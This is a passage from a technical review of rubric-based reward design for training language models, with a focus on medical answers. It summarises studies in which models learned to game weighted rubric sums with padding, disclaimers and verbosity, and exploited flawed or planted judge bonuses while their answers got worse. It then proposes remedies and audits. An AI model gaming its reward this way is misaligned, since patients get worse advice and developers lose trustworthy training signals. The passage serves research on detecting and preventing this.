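where dⱼ is the response's verdict on criterion j minus the group's average verdict. A response that beats its group on one heavily weighted criterion therefore gets a noisy signal, and one that is a little better on many criteria gets a steadier one. The researchers offer this as an intuition about why dropout helps, not as an established mechanism.

When the program dropped about half of the criteria one by one, it removed only 20% of the variance in the reward, partly because near-duplicates stayed in. Dropping similar criteria as a group removed about 30%. In training, grouping also raised the scores that the stronger judge gave to models of all three sizes tested, in both medicine and science.

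Dropout doesn't shift weight towards the criteria that vary, so it is compatible with criteria that are separate parts of value. But it can reward the wrong answers when it drops an important criterion. Whenever the program drops the dose criterion in group C, plain language alone decides the ranking, and the only answer with a safe dose gets a negative advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes that wrong signal as strong as any other. A developer could avoid this by never dropping the few criteria that a response must meet to be useful, though nobody seems to have tested this.

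## What models learn when trained on a weighted sum

Two studies from 2026 trained small models on weighted rubric sums, then graded the answers with methods not used in training. Both found that in medicine, the rubric score rose while the answers got worse. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to criteria missing from the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding the weighted scores together. A rubric author needs to know which explanation is right, because adding criteria won't fix a bad formula, and changing the formula won't reliably reward a quality that no criterion mentions.

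### Judge errors during training

A rubric score can rise because the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet, or because the criteria reward the wrong things. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each domain had one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models later applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

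Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was for things the answers didn't do. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

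In 36% of the wrong verdicts, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied but never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

*Rubric Dropout* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B. On the hard subset of HealthBench, the score from a strong judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, kept rising to 72%. In science, the strong judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. This is only a partial replication, because the two teams overlap and both took their rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of generated rubrics.

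A flaw in the judge alone can do this damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such a flaw by adding a bonus whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

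### The self-internalization gap

Consulting three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then compute the average log probability per token that the model assigns to those answers, with and without the rubric in the prompt:

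self-internalization gap = log probability without the rubric − log probability with it

The gap is normally negative because the model was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. If the gap moves towards zero, the model has become more likely to write such answers when given only the question.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward was much less useful for deciding when to stop, because with a weak judge it was still rising long after the panel's score had peaked. Across three sizes of medical model, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, while stopping at the training reward's peak gave one between 0.45 and 1.81 points below.

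The gap is measured against the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

In the same experiment, the untrained model earned 75% of the panel's points when it had the medical rubrics in its prompt. When trained against the weak judge and given only the question, it never earned more than about 38%. So the model could already meet most of the rubrics' requirements when it knew them. Training may partly instill a habit of including whatever rubrics usually require.

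### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

The strong-judge medical run is the best test of the rubrics themselves, because the judge made fewer errors. When the panel compared answers from before and after training with the rubric in view, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

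| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

To explain this, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. This imbalance makes sense because a rubric author can list the facts that a good answer contains, but not every way an answer can mislead or ramble.

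Training improved the model on the criteria that carried more weight. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to any medical answer, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims, so patients who read the whole answer see more errors, though the proportion of claims that were false apparently did not rise. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, meeting more presence criteria correlated with more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not with the error rate (−0.01).

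The judges' instructions probably enlarged the reversal. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same error rate. Under the instructions, judges should also score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but judges with different instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

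On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 above. Where both panels had a majority winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts. HealthBench's criteria are better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence, but the model wasn't trained on them, so the smaller decline can't show that training on balanced rubrics would be safer.

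Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest adding criteria for absence as a next step. They trained only once per setting. Every run used a weighted sum, so their results are equally consistent with the sum being the cause.

### Equal pay for easy and hard criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with three random seeds, and graded the results on coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score under a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training used neither set of criteria.

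After training, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which is that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

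The paper's explanation starts from the expected reward, which is the weighted sum with each verdict replaced by pᵢ, the probability that the model meets criterion i. Raising any pᵢ by ten percentage points increases the expected reward in proportion to the criterion's weight, wᵢ, however hard the improvement is to make. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink fluids may carry the same weight, although the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes one sentence. Suppose the same amount of training could raise either the share of answers with the reminder from 30% to 95% or the share with the right decision from 40% to 45%. With equal weights, improving the reminder would add 13 times as much to the expected reward. The decision would need 13 times the reminder's weight for the two improvements to add the same amount.

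This argument is about what the reward favours and does not prove what GRPO will find. If it is right, small, shallow additions should raise the reward, which the researchers could check before training.

### Grouping the criteria

Their remedy, ProRubric, applies conjunctive grouping to the whole rubric. It sorts the criteria into two to five all-or-nothing groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation:

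reward = (W₁g₁ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

Here g is the product of the verdicts in a group, where a verdict is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids the fault in a negative one. W is the sum of the absolute values of the group's weights.

Under ProRubric, the reward for meeting a criterion depends on the other criteria in its group. Suppose four criteria worth 10 points each form a group in a 100-point rubric, and the model becomes ten percentage points more likely to meet one of them. With a weighted sum, the expected reward always increases by 1 point. With ProRubric, if the verdicts are independent, the increase is 2.9 points when the other three criteria each have a 90% chance of being met, and 0.1 points when they each have a 30% chance. The model therefore gains more from completing one group than from meeting some of the criteria in several.

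In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on the whole paragraph, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that voids the group, such as presenting an urgent situation as non-urgent. The group scores are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one stage by passing others. The paragraphs also have many parts, and the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found in their judges was accepting a criterion that was only partly met.

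To test the incentives, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured the change in reward, in points out of 100. The middle column shows the change when the criteria keep their original wording but each group gets one verdict.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
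| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming one more item raises the score far more than deleting the key recommendation lowers it. Grouping removes the reward for naming items, as intended, but barely increases the penalty for leaving out the recommendation. One possible reason is that many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group, so leaving out the recommendation couldn't lower their scores on it any further. This suggests that grouping helps mainly by no longer rewarding fragments, and less by penalizing a missed decision.

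### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then trained the 4B model on several rewards that each changed one part of the original setup. All figures in the table are averages over three seeds, except those for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
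| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

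Length alone doesn't explain the decline. Halving the response limit shortened the answers by 42% but raised appropriateness by only a point, while training on the holistic score did much better with answers of nearly full length. Length may still contribute, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

Changing the weights didn't help either. The new scheme tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicate or formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests. If the criteria began with similar weights, this raised the critical ones from about 14% of the total to 38%. That is a large change for most rubrics, but small compared with the factor of 13 in the fluids example. The result is evidence against ordinary reweighting, but it doesn't rule out every set of weights.

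Under the weighted sum, a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its untrained version, restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. At the highest penalty setting, the model scored 49.3 on appropriateness and 28.4 on coverage. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

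The training data did not cause the problem. Training the model to imitate the answers released with the dataset, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and coverage to 35.1. Picking the best of a few answers by rubric score exploits the rubric's faults far less than hundreds of updates do. But the model in training did not write these answers, so other differences may matter too. Imitation lowered the model's score on MedQA, a medical exam, from 65.2 to 59.5.

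A reward can succeed without an all-or-nothing rule. ProRubric did just as well with four levels of credit per group, and the holistic score matched it even though it lets the judge forgive one failure because of other strengths. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns points by itself. This fits with Lv and colleagues' finding that GEAR's soft discounts worked better than hard gates. Using a single all-or-nothing group of criteria also had a practical drawback, since about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses tied and the model learned nothing from them.

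### Testing both explanations

An experiment in the appendix of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* directly tests the missing-criteria explanation. The researchers kept the weighted sum but added one criterion to every rubric: the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Without the added criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
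| Holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Training on the plain sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Adding the criterion recovered 8.2 of them, and grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9. ProRubric with the added criterion recovered 17.1. The missing criterion and the lack of grouping therefore each seem to account for roughly 30% of the loss, and a rubric author can make both changes.

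The researchers don't count the criterion as part of ProRubric because it is nearly the same as the physician criteria used in the evaluation. That is fair when comparing methods. For a rubric author, though, the similarity shows that physicians cared about something the rubrics had left out. The judge applied the criterion rather badly. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% after an edit added rubric terms, and only 57% after an edit deleted the key sentence. The criterion therefore discouraged padding much more than it discouraged leaving out the main advice.

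Neither the holistic score nor ProRubric cleanly separates the explanations. A judge that rates the whole answer may penalize padding even if no criterion mentions it, and ProRubric's failure clauses add conditions that the original rubric lacked. Grouping the criteria without rewording them tests the formula more cleanly.

The two faults are also connected. Adding one warning sign to a two-line answer about a feverish baby improves it, but adding a twentieth makes the important one harder to find. The value of each addition depends on how much the answer already contains, and a plain sum can't represent that interaction. If the rubric has no criterion for focus, the score also doesn't measure how much focus the answer loses.

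Results from other domains complicate both explanations. The researchers scored answers in four domains on the same four general criteria: addressing the request first, adapting to the user, avoiding redundancy and stating uncertainty. The table shows how the scores changed from those of the untrained model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
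| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, changing only the formula, by grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically, recovered at most 3.2 points, whereas ProRubric, which rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. The science criteria often require a specific derivation, so just naming an item earned nothing, but correct material that nobody had requested still earned points under the weighted sum.

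Answers to writing tasks improved under the plain sum, and the researchers don't know why. The weighted sum gave 18.9 points for unrequested material in writing, not much less than the 22.7 it gave in medicine. An incentive to add material therefore doesn't always make answers worse. The domains also differ in the length and style of their rubrics, which makes it hard to isolate a cause.

### How far to trust the judges

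Language models did all the grading in both studies. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). It did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). This lower agreement is a concern when training makes answers four times as long.

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness according to three judges, by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. The judges also disagreed on whether ProRubric was better than no training. In blind comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model over the untrained one 67% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model 80% of the time.

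Some of the damage may also come from a training judge that is easily fooled. After training on the weighted sum, Doubao-lite gave a pass where DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a fail on about 45% of the physician criteria, up from 27.5% before training. The study didn't repeat the training with a stronger judge, so its results don't isolate this effect as the first study's did.

### Losing qualities that the rubric does reward

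Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a model can also get worse on qualities already in its rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's chat prompts and sorted the criteria into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. The total score rose throughout training, but the style score stagnated, and the score for conciseness, which made up a third of the style weight, fell steadily. Adding a missing criterion is therefore not always enough, because heavier criteria can outweigh it.

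Their remedy still adds the scores but changes their effective weights. Like GDPO, it standardises scores within the group of responses, but it does so by dimension and then weights the dimensions equally. Over the last third of training, this method averaged 72.5 on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary sum. The untrained model scored 61.8, so the ordinary sum still helped on this measure. Averaging the dimensions equally without standardising them gave only 64.8, probably because the dimensions whose scores varied most dominated the average.

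Xia and colleagues also found evidence that the rubrics were missing criteria. Training on a general model of human preferences, with no rubric, gave a score of 77.1 on Arena-Hard. Adding only the part of that model's score that the rubric dimensions couldn't predict gave 79.6. The preference model evidently captured something valuable that the rubrics lacked, at least by the standards of Arena-Hard's judge.

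Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a medical model's answers averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training on human-written rubrics and 364 after training on the paper's own reusable rubrics. The researchers warn that a short answer can still exploit a rubric in other ways.

### Correcting HealthBench for length

OpenAI now applies the length correction from HealthBench Professional to its results on the other versions of HealthBench too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much the score rises with length, and set a penalty for each version:

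| Version | Points deducted per 500 characters above 2,000 |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |

The tiny penalty on the Consensus version suggests that extra length adds few points under the criteria physicians agreed on, and many more under the criteria written for individual conversations. This fits the split between appropriateness and coverage, although OpenAI's models already score about 95 on the Consensus version, so they have little room to improve.

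The adjustment can change which model scores highest. GPT-5.1, whose answers average 4,222 characters, has the highest unadjusted HealthBench score of the five models OpenAI lists (64.2) but the lowest adjusted score (50.9).

A length penalty can also become a target. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system that combines several agents, responded to the penalty on HealthBench Professional by instructing the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The system was told to cut filler but keep doses, warning signs and possible diagnoses, a distinction the penalty doesn't make.

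The formula in *KMed-31B Technical Report* also adds points to answers shorter than 2,000 characters. On HealthBench Hard, an empty answer would receive a bonus of about 16 points out of 100. This hardly matters when evaluating a model that always tries to answer, but in training, the formula would reward a model for leaving the hardest questions blank whenever its best attempt would score less than the bonus.

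## Auditing a rubric before and during training

Developers can find many of a rubric's faults before training starts, and most of the rest early enough to stop the run. The table lists seven checks in the order it makes sense to run them. The first four need only the rubric, a few experts and some sample responses.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the weights with an independent panel's view of what is essential | Heavy weights on criteria that experts consider secondary | Criteria that nobody wrote |
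| 2. Compute how much of the score survives one essential failure | Essential criteria that are cheap to miss | Combinations of failures |
| 3. Have experts rank pairs of responses on which the criteria disagree | Responses in the wrong order | Gaps of the wrong size |
| 4. Vary the weights | Rankings that depend on doubtful weights | Rankings that are wrong under all plausible weights |
| 5. Track held-out criteria during training | Gains limited to the criteria in the reward | Faults that both sets of criteria share |
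| 6. Have judges compare responses without the rubric | An overall decline | Biases that the judges share |
| 7. Have experts rate a sample | A decline that model judges overlook | Small declines and rare errors |

A more familiar check is whether two judges give the same verdicts. It is worth running, but it can't replace any of these seven.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Even if two judges agreed on every verdict in the bicarbonate rubric, the rubric would still score an answer without a dose above one that gives it. Test theory, the study of how to build exams and questionnaires, distinguishes *reliability*, how consistent results are across judges or occasions, for example, from *validity*, how well they measure what they are meant to measure. *Validity concerns with the Revised Study Process Questionnaire (R-SPQ-2F)* explains that reliability is necessary for validity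 but doesn't guarantee it. It is necessary because if two judges often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a test covers the whole domain of interest. A test can fall short by being too narrow to cover important facets of its subject, a problem the psychologist Samuel Messick described as *construct underrepresentation* (*How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?*). For example, the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied put so little weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content that answers could get worse even when judges agreed on every verdict.

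A score can also reflect something it shouldn't. *Psychometrics in experimental psychology* gives the example of a language test that also requires motivation, so that motivated people score higher whatever their language ability. This can make the test more reliable, because motivation differs consistently between people. In one of the paper's worked examples, the more reliable of two measures of learning is worse at detecting the effects of the experiments. Answer length could likewise make rubric scores more reliable without making them more valid, since every judge sees the same long answer and finds more criteria to credit.

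*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) measures how far agreement and validity can diverge. It studies rubrics that apply to many prompts and treats each one as the specification for a measuring instrument, because changing the rubric changes what the same judge measures. To test an instrument, one model writes 500 responses per criterion, designed to score well while violating the criterion's intent. The *fool rate* is the share of these responses that the judge scores at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirms as exploits.

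Two short rubrics had almost identical agreement between judges on the same dataset of human preferences (0.81, where 1 is perfect), but one had a fool rate of 30% and the other 69%. These rates are rough, because people confirmed only 73% of the exploits that the checking model identified, but agreement clearly did not reflect the difference. Across four datasets, rewriting the criteria of another rubric set, for instance by stating what not to reward, lowered its fool rate from 46% to 36% and left agreement almost unchanged. Roy and colleagues did not test the rubrics as training rewards.

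Agreement is worth measuring separately at each weight, because an average can hide low agreement on the criteria that matter most. In *Autorubric*, two judges scored research reports by three AI systems against criteria with weights from 1 to 3. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.48 on criteria with a weight of 1, 0.57 for a weight of 2 and 0.53 for a weight of 3. On the criteria with a weight of 3, it was 0.64 for the weakest system and 0.31 for the strongest. Part of that gap comes from the correction for chance, which lowers the figure more when most verdicts are the same, but raw agreement was also lower for the strongest system, at 77% compared with 84% for the weakest. If judges agree less about better responses, agreement measured on the untrained model's responses will overstate agreement later in training.

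### Comparing the weights with a panel

An independent panel can check the weights without seeing any responses. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, by Aich and colleagues at the data company Snorkel AI, sorts rubric faults into nine types, a taxonomy named RIFT. For one of them, miscalibrated weighting, it offers three measures. All three start from a method that C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, in which each panel member says whether a criterion is essential to the task. If n of N members say yes, the criterion's *content validity ratio* is

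CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the criterion essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. Criteria with a positive ratio are the rubric's *core*. The measures are:

- *Ordering calibration*, the rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and the CVRs. It is 1 if both put the criteria in the same order, and negative if the heavier criteria tend to be the less essential ones.
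- *Core weight share*, the core criteria's share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs.
- *Failure score retention*, the share of the score that a response keeps if it misses only the core criterion with the smallest weight. If that weight is w, the formula is 1 − |w| / (|w₁| + … + |wₖ|).

The next table shows the method applied to the full bicarbonate rubric, with invented votes from five physicians. It includes the weights that the rubric-writing model produced and the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to the labels for training.

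| Criterion | Original weight | Training weight | Votes for "essential" | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Explains the partial correction | 4 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | −1 if missing | 0.9 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Applies the formula | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | 0.7 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.6 |
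| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.0 |

The ordering calibration is 0.39 for the original weights and 0.68 for the training weights, mainly because the training weights give the overcorrection warning more weight. The core weight share rises only from 43% to 49%, so under either set of weights, more than half of the score comes from criteria that most of these physicians consider inessential.

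Aich and colleagues applied the measures to 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional tasks from the benchmark GDPval and half for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. For each task's panel, GPT-5.5 invented five experts, such as an interventional cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a review of ambulance records, and a language model voted in each role. The study therefore compares human weights with a language model's votes on what is essential, and where the two conflict, the human weights may be right.

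The average ordering calibration was 0.195, so the weights agreed only weakly with the panel's ratings. Twelve rubrics had no score because the panel rated all their criteria the same. Of the other 48, ten had a negative score, which Aich and colleagues describe as weighting the criteria backwards.

The ten rubrics with negative correlations may not be a distinct group of bad rubrics. The rubrics averaged roughly 14 criteria, and a rank correlation over so few items varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If every rubric had the same true correlation of 0.195, chance alone would make about 12 of the 48 negative. The weak average is therefore better evidence than the count of ten. A negative correlation doesn't prove that a rubric is faulty, but it is a reason to reread it.

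A real panel of five also gives coarse results, because one changed vote moves a criterion's CVR by 0.4. The panel should see a worst and a best level for each criterion, as with any question about importance.

Importance labels from the rubric's author can't replace the panel. In *PRBench*, experts choose a severity level for each criterion before they choose its weight, so a "critically important" criterion gets 8 to 10 points and a "slightly important" one gets 1 to 3. This keeps individual weights consistent, but the same person supplies both judgements. It also doesn't limit the totals, so four slightly important criteria worth 3 points each outweigh a critical one worth 10.

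Reading the criteria more carefully is no substitute either. Aich and colleagues took 35 of the rubrics and moved weight from core to other criteria without changing the wording. Of 17 other quality measures, most of which depend only on the wording, 16 did not change. They also asked a language model to name the fault in rubrics with deliberately damaged wording. It was right 57% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

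### How much of the score survives one failure

Calculating failure score retention takes only arithmetic once someone has named the essential criteria. The RIFT taxonomy gives the example of a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. A bad rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, and 1 for the recommendation. A memo that recommends nothing but meets the other criteria keeps 15 of 16 points, or 94%. A better rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the figure and 1 for the filename, so the same memo keeps 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

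For the bicarbonate rubric, retention depends on which criteria are essential:

| Essential failure | Kept under original weights | Kept under training weights |
|---|---|---|
| No safe dose, or no formula | 18/23, or 78% | 4.3/5.3, or 81% |
| No explanation of the partial correction | 19/23, or 83% | 4.6/5.3, or 87% |
| No mention of overcorrection risk | 22/23, or 96% | 4.4/5.3, or 83% |

The total is 23 rather than 22 because the formula counts an avoided penalty as credit. Under the original weights, retention is 78% if the core is only the two criteria labeled Essential and 96% if it also includes the overcorrection warning.

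The 60 human-written rubrics had an average retention of 95%, mostly because they are long. In a rubric with 14 equally weighted criteria, missing any one of them leaves 93% of the score. Retention in long rubrics is also so close to 100% that it can't rise much further. When Aich and colleagues shifted weight away from the core criteria until they held only 8% of the total, retention rose from 95.6% to 99.6%.

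Comparing retention with an expert's opinion of the same response is more informative. Suppose a physician says that an answer that lacks only the dose deserves 40% of full marks. The other criteria total 18 points, so the dose would need a weight of 18 × 0.6/0.4 = 27 instead of 5. If the physician says the answer deserves no marks, the rubric needs a veto. The RIFT measures don't cover vetoes or other gates, so for a rubric that has them, the author should run the incomplete response through the reward formula.

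### Pairs on which the criteria disagree

If one response meets every criterion that another meets and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights, so the pair can't test the weights. With six positive criteria, 665 of the 2,016 possible pairs of different patterns of met and unmet criteria are of this kind. The share is probably higher among real responses, because good ones tend to do well on several criteria at once. The author should therefore choose or write pairs in which each response meets a criterion that the other misses, including some that set one hard criterion against several easy ones. The crossed-response test for interactions and the edits that researchers used to predict reward hacking can supply more of these pairs.

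Experts then judge which response in each pair is better, without seeing the scores or weights. If the rubric's order matches theirs on 30 out of 30 pairs, it could still be wrong on up to about 10% of similar pairs. At least two experts should judge the same pairs, because a rubric can't be expected to match experts more often than they agree with each other.

A rubric's author can also use the rankings to test each criterion separately. Roy and colleagues note that many pairs of responses may differ in a quality such as brevity, even though the better response has that quality only about half the time. When they kept only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, a judge's agreement with human preferences rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. The rubric's author should read a criterion before dropping it on this evidence, since responses that meet a valuable criterion may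 lose for some other reason.

### Varying the weights

When experts disagree with the rubric about a pair, the author needs to know whether a reasonable change in the weights would fix it. The calculation needs only the weights of criteria that one response meets and the other misses. These are three comparisons from the bicarbonate rubric, without the overcorrection criterion:

| Only response A has | Only response B has | Original weights | Training weights |
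|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, calculation steps, patient data, base deficit | Safe dose | 12 to 5 | 2.4 to 1.0 |
| Formula, calculation steps, patient data | Safe dose, explanation | 11 to 9 | 2.4 to 1.7 |
| Explanation, base deficit | Safe dose | 6 to 5 | 1.0 to 1.0 |

The weight on the dose criterion would have to rise by a factor of 2.4 relative to the other criteria to reverse the first ranking. The other two rankings reverse at a factor of about 1.2, and the last one is already a tie under the training weights.

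The rubric's author can use known biases in how people state weights to decide how large a change to test. In the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, switching from SMART to swing weighting changed the ratio between the top and bottom weights by a factor of about 2.2. A ranking that reverses at a factor of 1.2 is therefore unsettled, and an expert should review that pair of answers. The first ranking, which puts the answer without a dose on top, barely holds at 2.2. A stable ranking can still be wrong, and if the experts reject it, small adjustments to the weights won't help. The author should then look for overlapping criteria, a missing veto or the wrong formula.

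For training, the author should also recalculate the advantages. In the earlier GRPO example with four bicarbonate answers, the original weights gave the no-dose answer an advantage of +0.27 and each bare answer −0.05. Counting the calculation once and using the physician's swing weights changes these to +0.04 and +0.16, so training would reinforce the two bare answers instead of discouraging them. A developer who has stored the judge's verdicts can count these sign changes over thousands of groups without running the judge again.

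### Tracking a run

A rising reward shows little more than that the optimiser is working. Rescoring the responses with a stronger judge on the same rubric can show whether they really meet more criteria, and the self-internalization gap gives a similar signal with less compute. Neither check can reveal a fault in the rubric itself, so a developer also needs measures that don't depend on it.

*Held-out criteria* are requirements that never enter the reward. Setting aside a random fifth of the rubric is easy but makes a weak check, because the same author wrote both parts and probably overlooked the same things in each. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model's coverage rose on criteria that were new to it, while its appropriateness fell. Held-out criteria like those for coverage would have missed that decline.

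The appropriateness criteria for the question about a feverish baby show what to write instead. One is against wordy referrals. Another requires the response to ask for the missing facts needed to tell whether the situation is an emergency, or to say what to do in each likely case. Adding more facts to the response satisfies neither criterion. Someone who hasn't seen the training rubric should write such criteria, starting from what the user needs to do next.

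In *rubric-free judgements*, judges compare the current model's responses with the untrained model's, seeing only the prompt and the two responses. These comparisons can detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover. However, model judges have their own biases and may all favour long or confident-sounding responses, so it helps to use judges from different developers and report their results separately.

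Experts are the most expensive judges and should see the same kind of blind pairs. With 50 pairs, the share they prefer is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Fifty responses are also too few to reliably find rare but dangerous ones. If one answer in 100 recommends a lethal dose, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 does. For essential criteria, a model judge should check thousands of responses, and experts should review the ones it fails and a sample of the ones it passes.

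### Deciding in advance when to stop

Written rules make it harder to explain away a warning, which is tempting because by then the developer has paid for much of the run and the reward is probably still rising. They also guard against choosing the most flattering result. In *Autorubric*'s training run, the best of ten checkpoints gained 0.039 on the prompts used to pick it. When a different judge scored fresh responses, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

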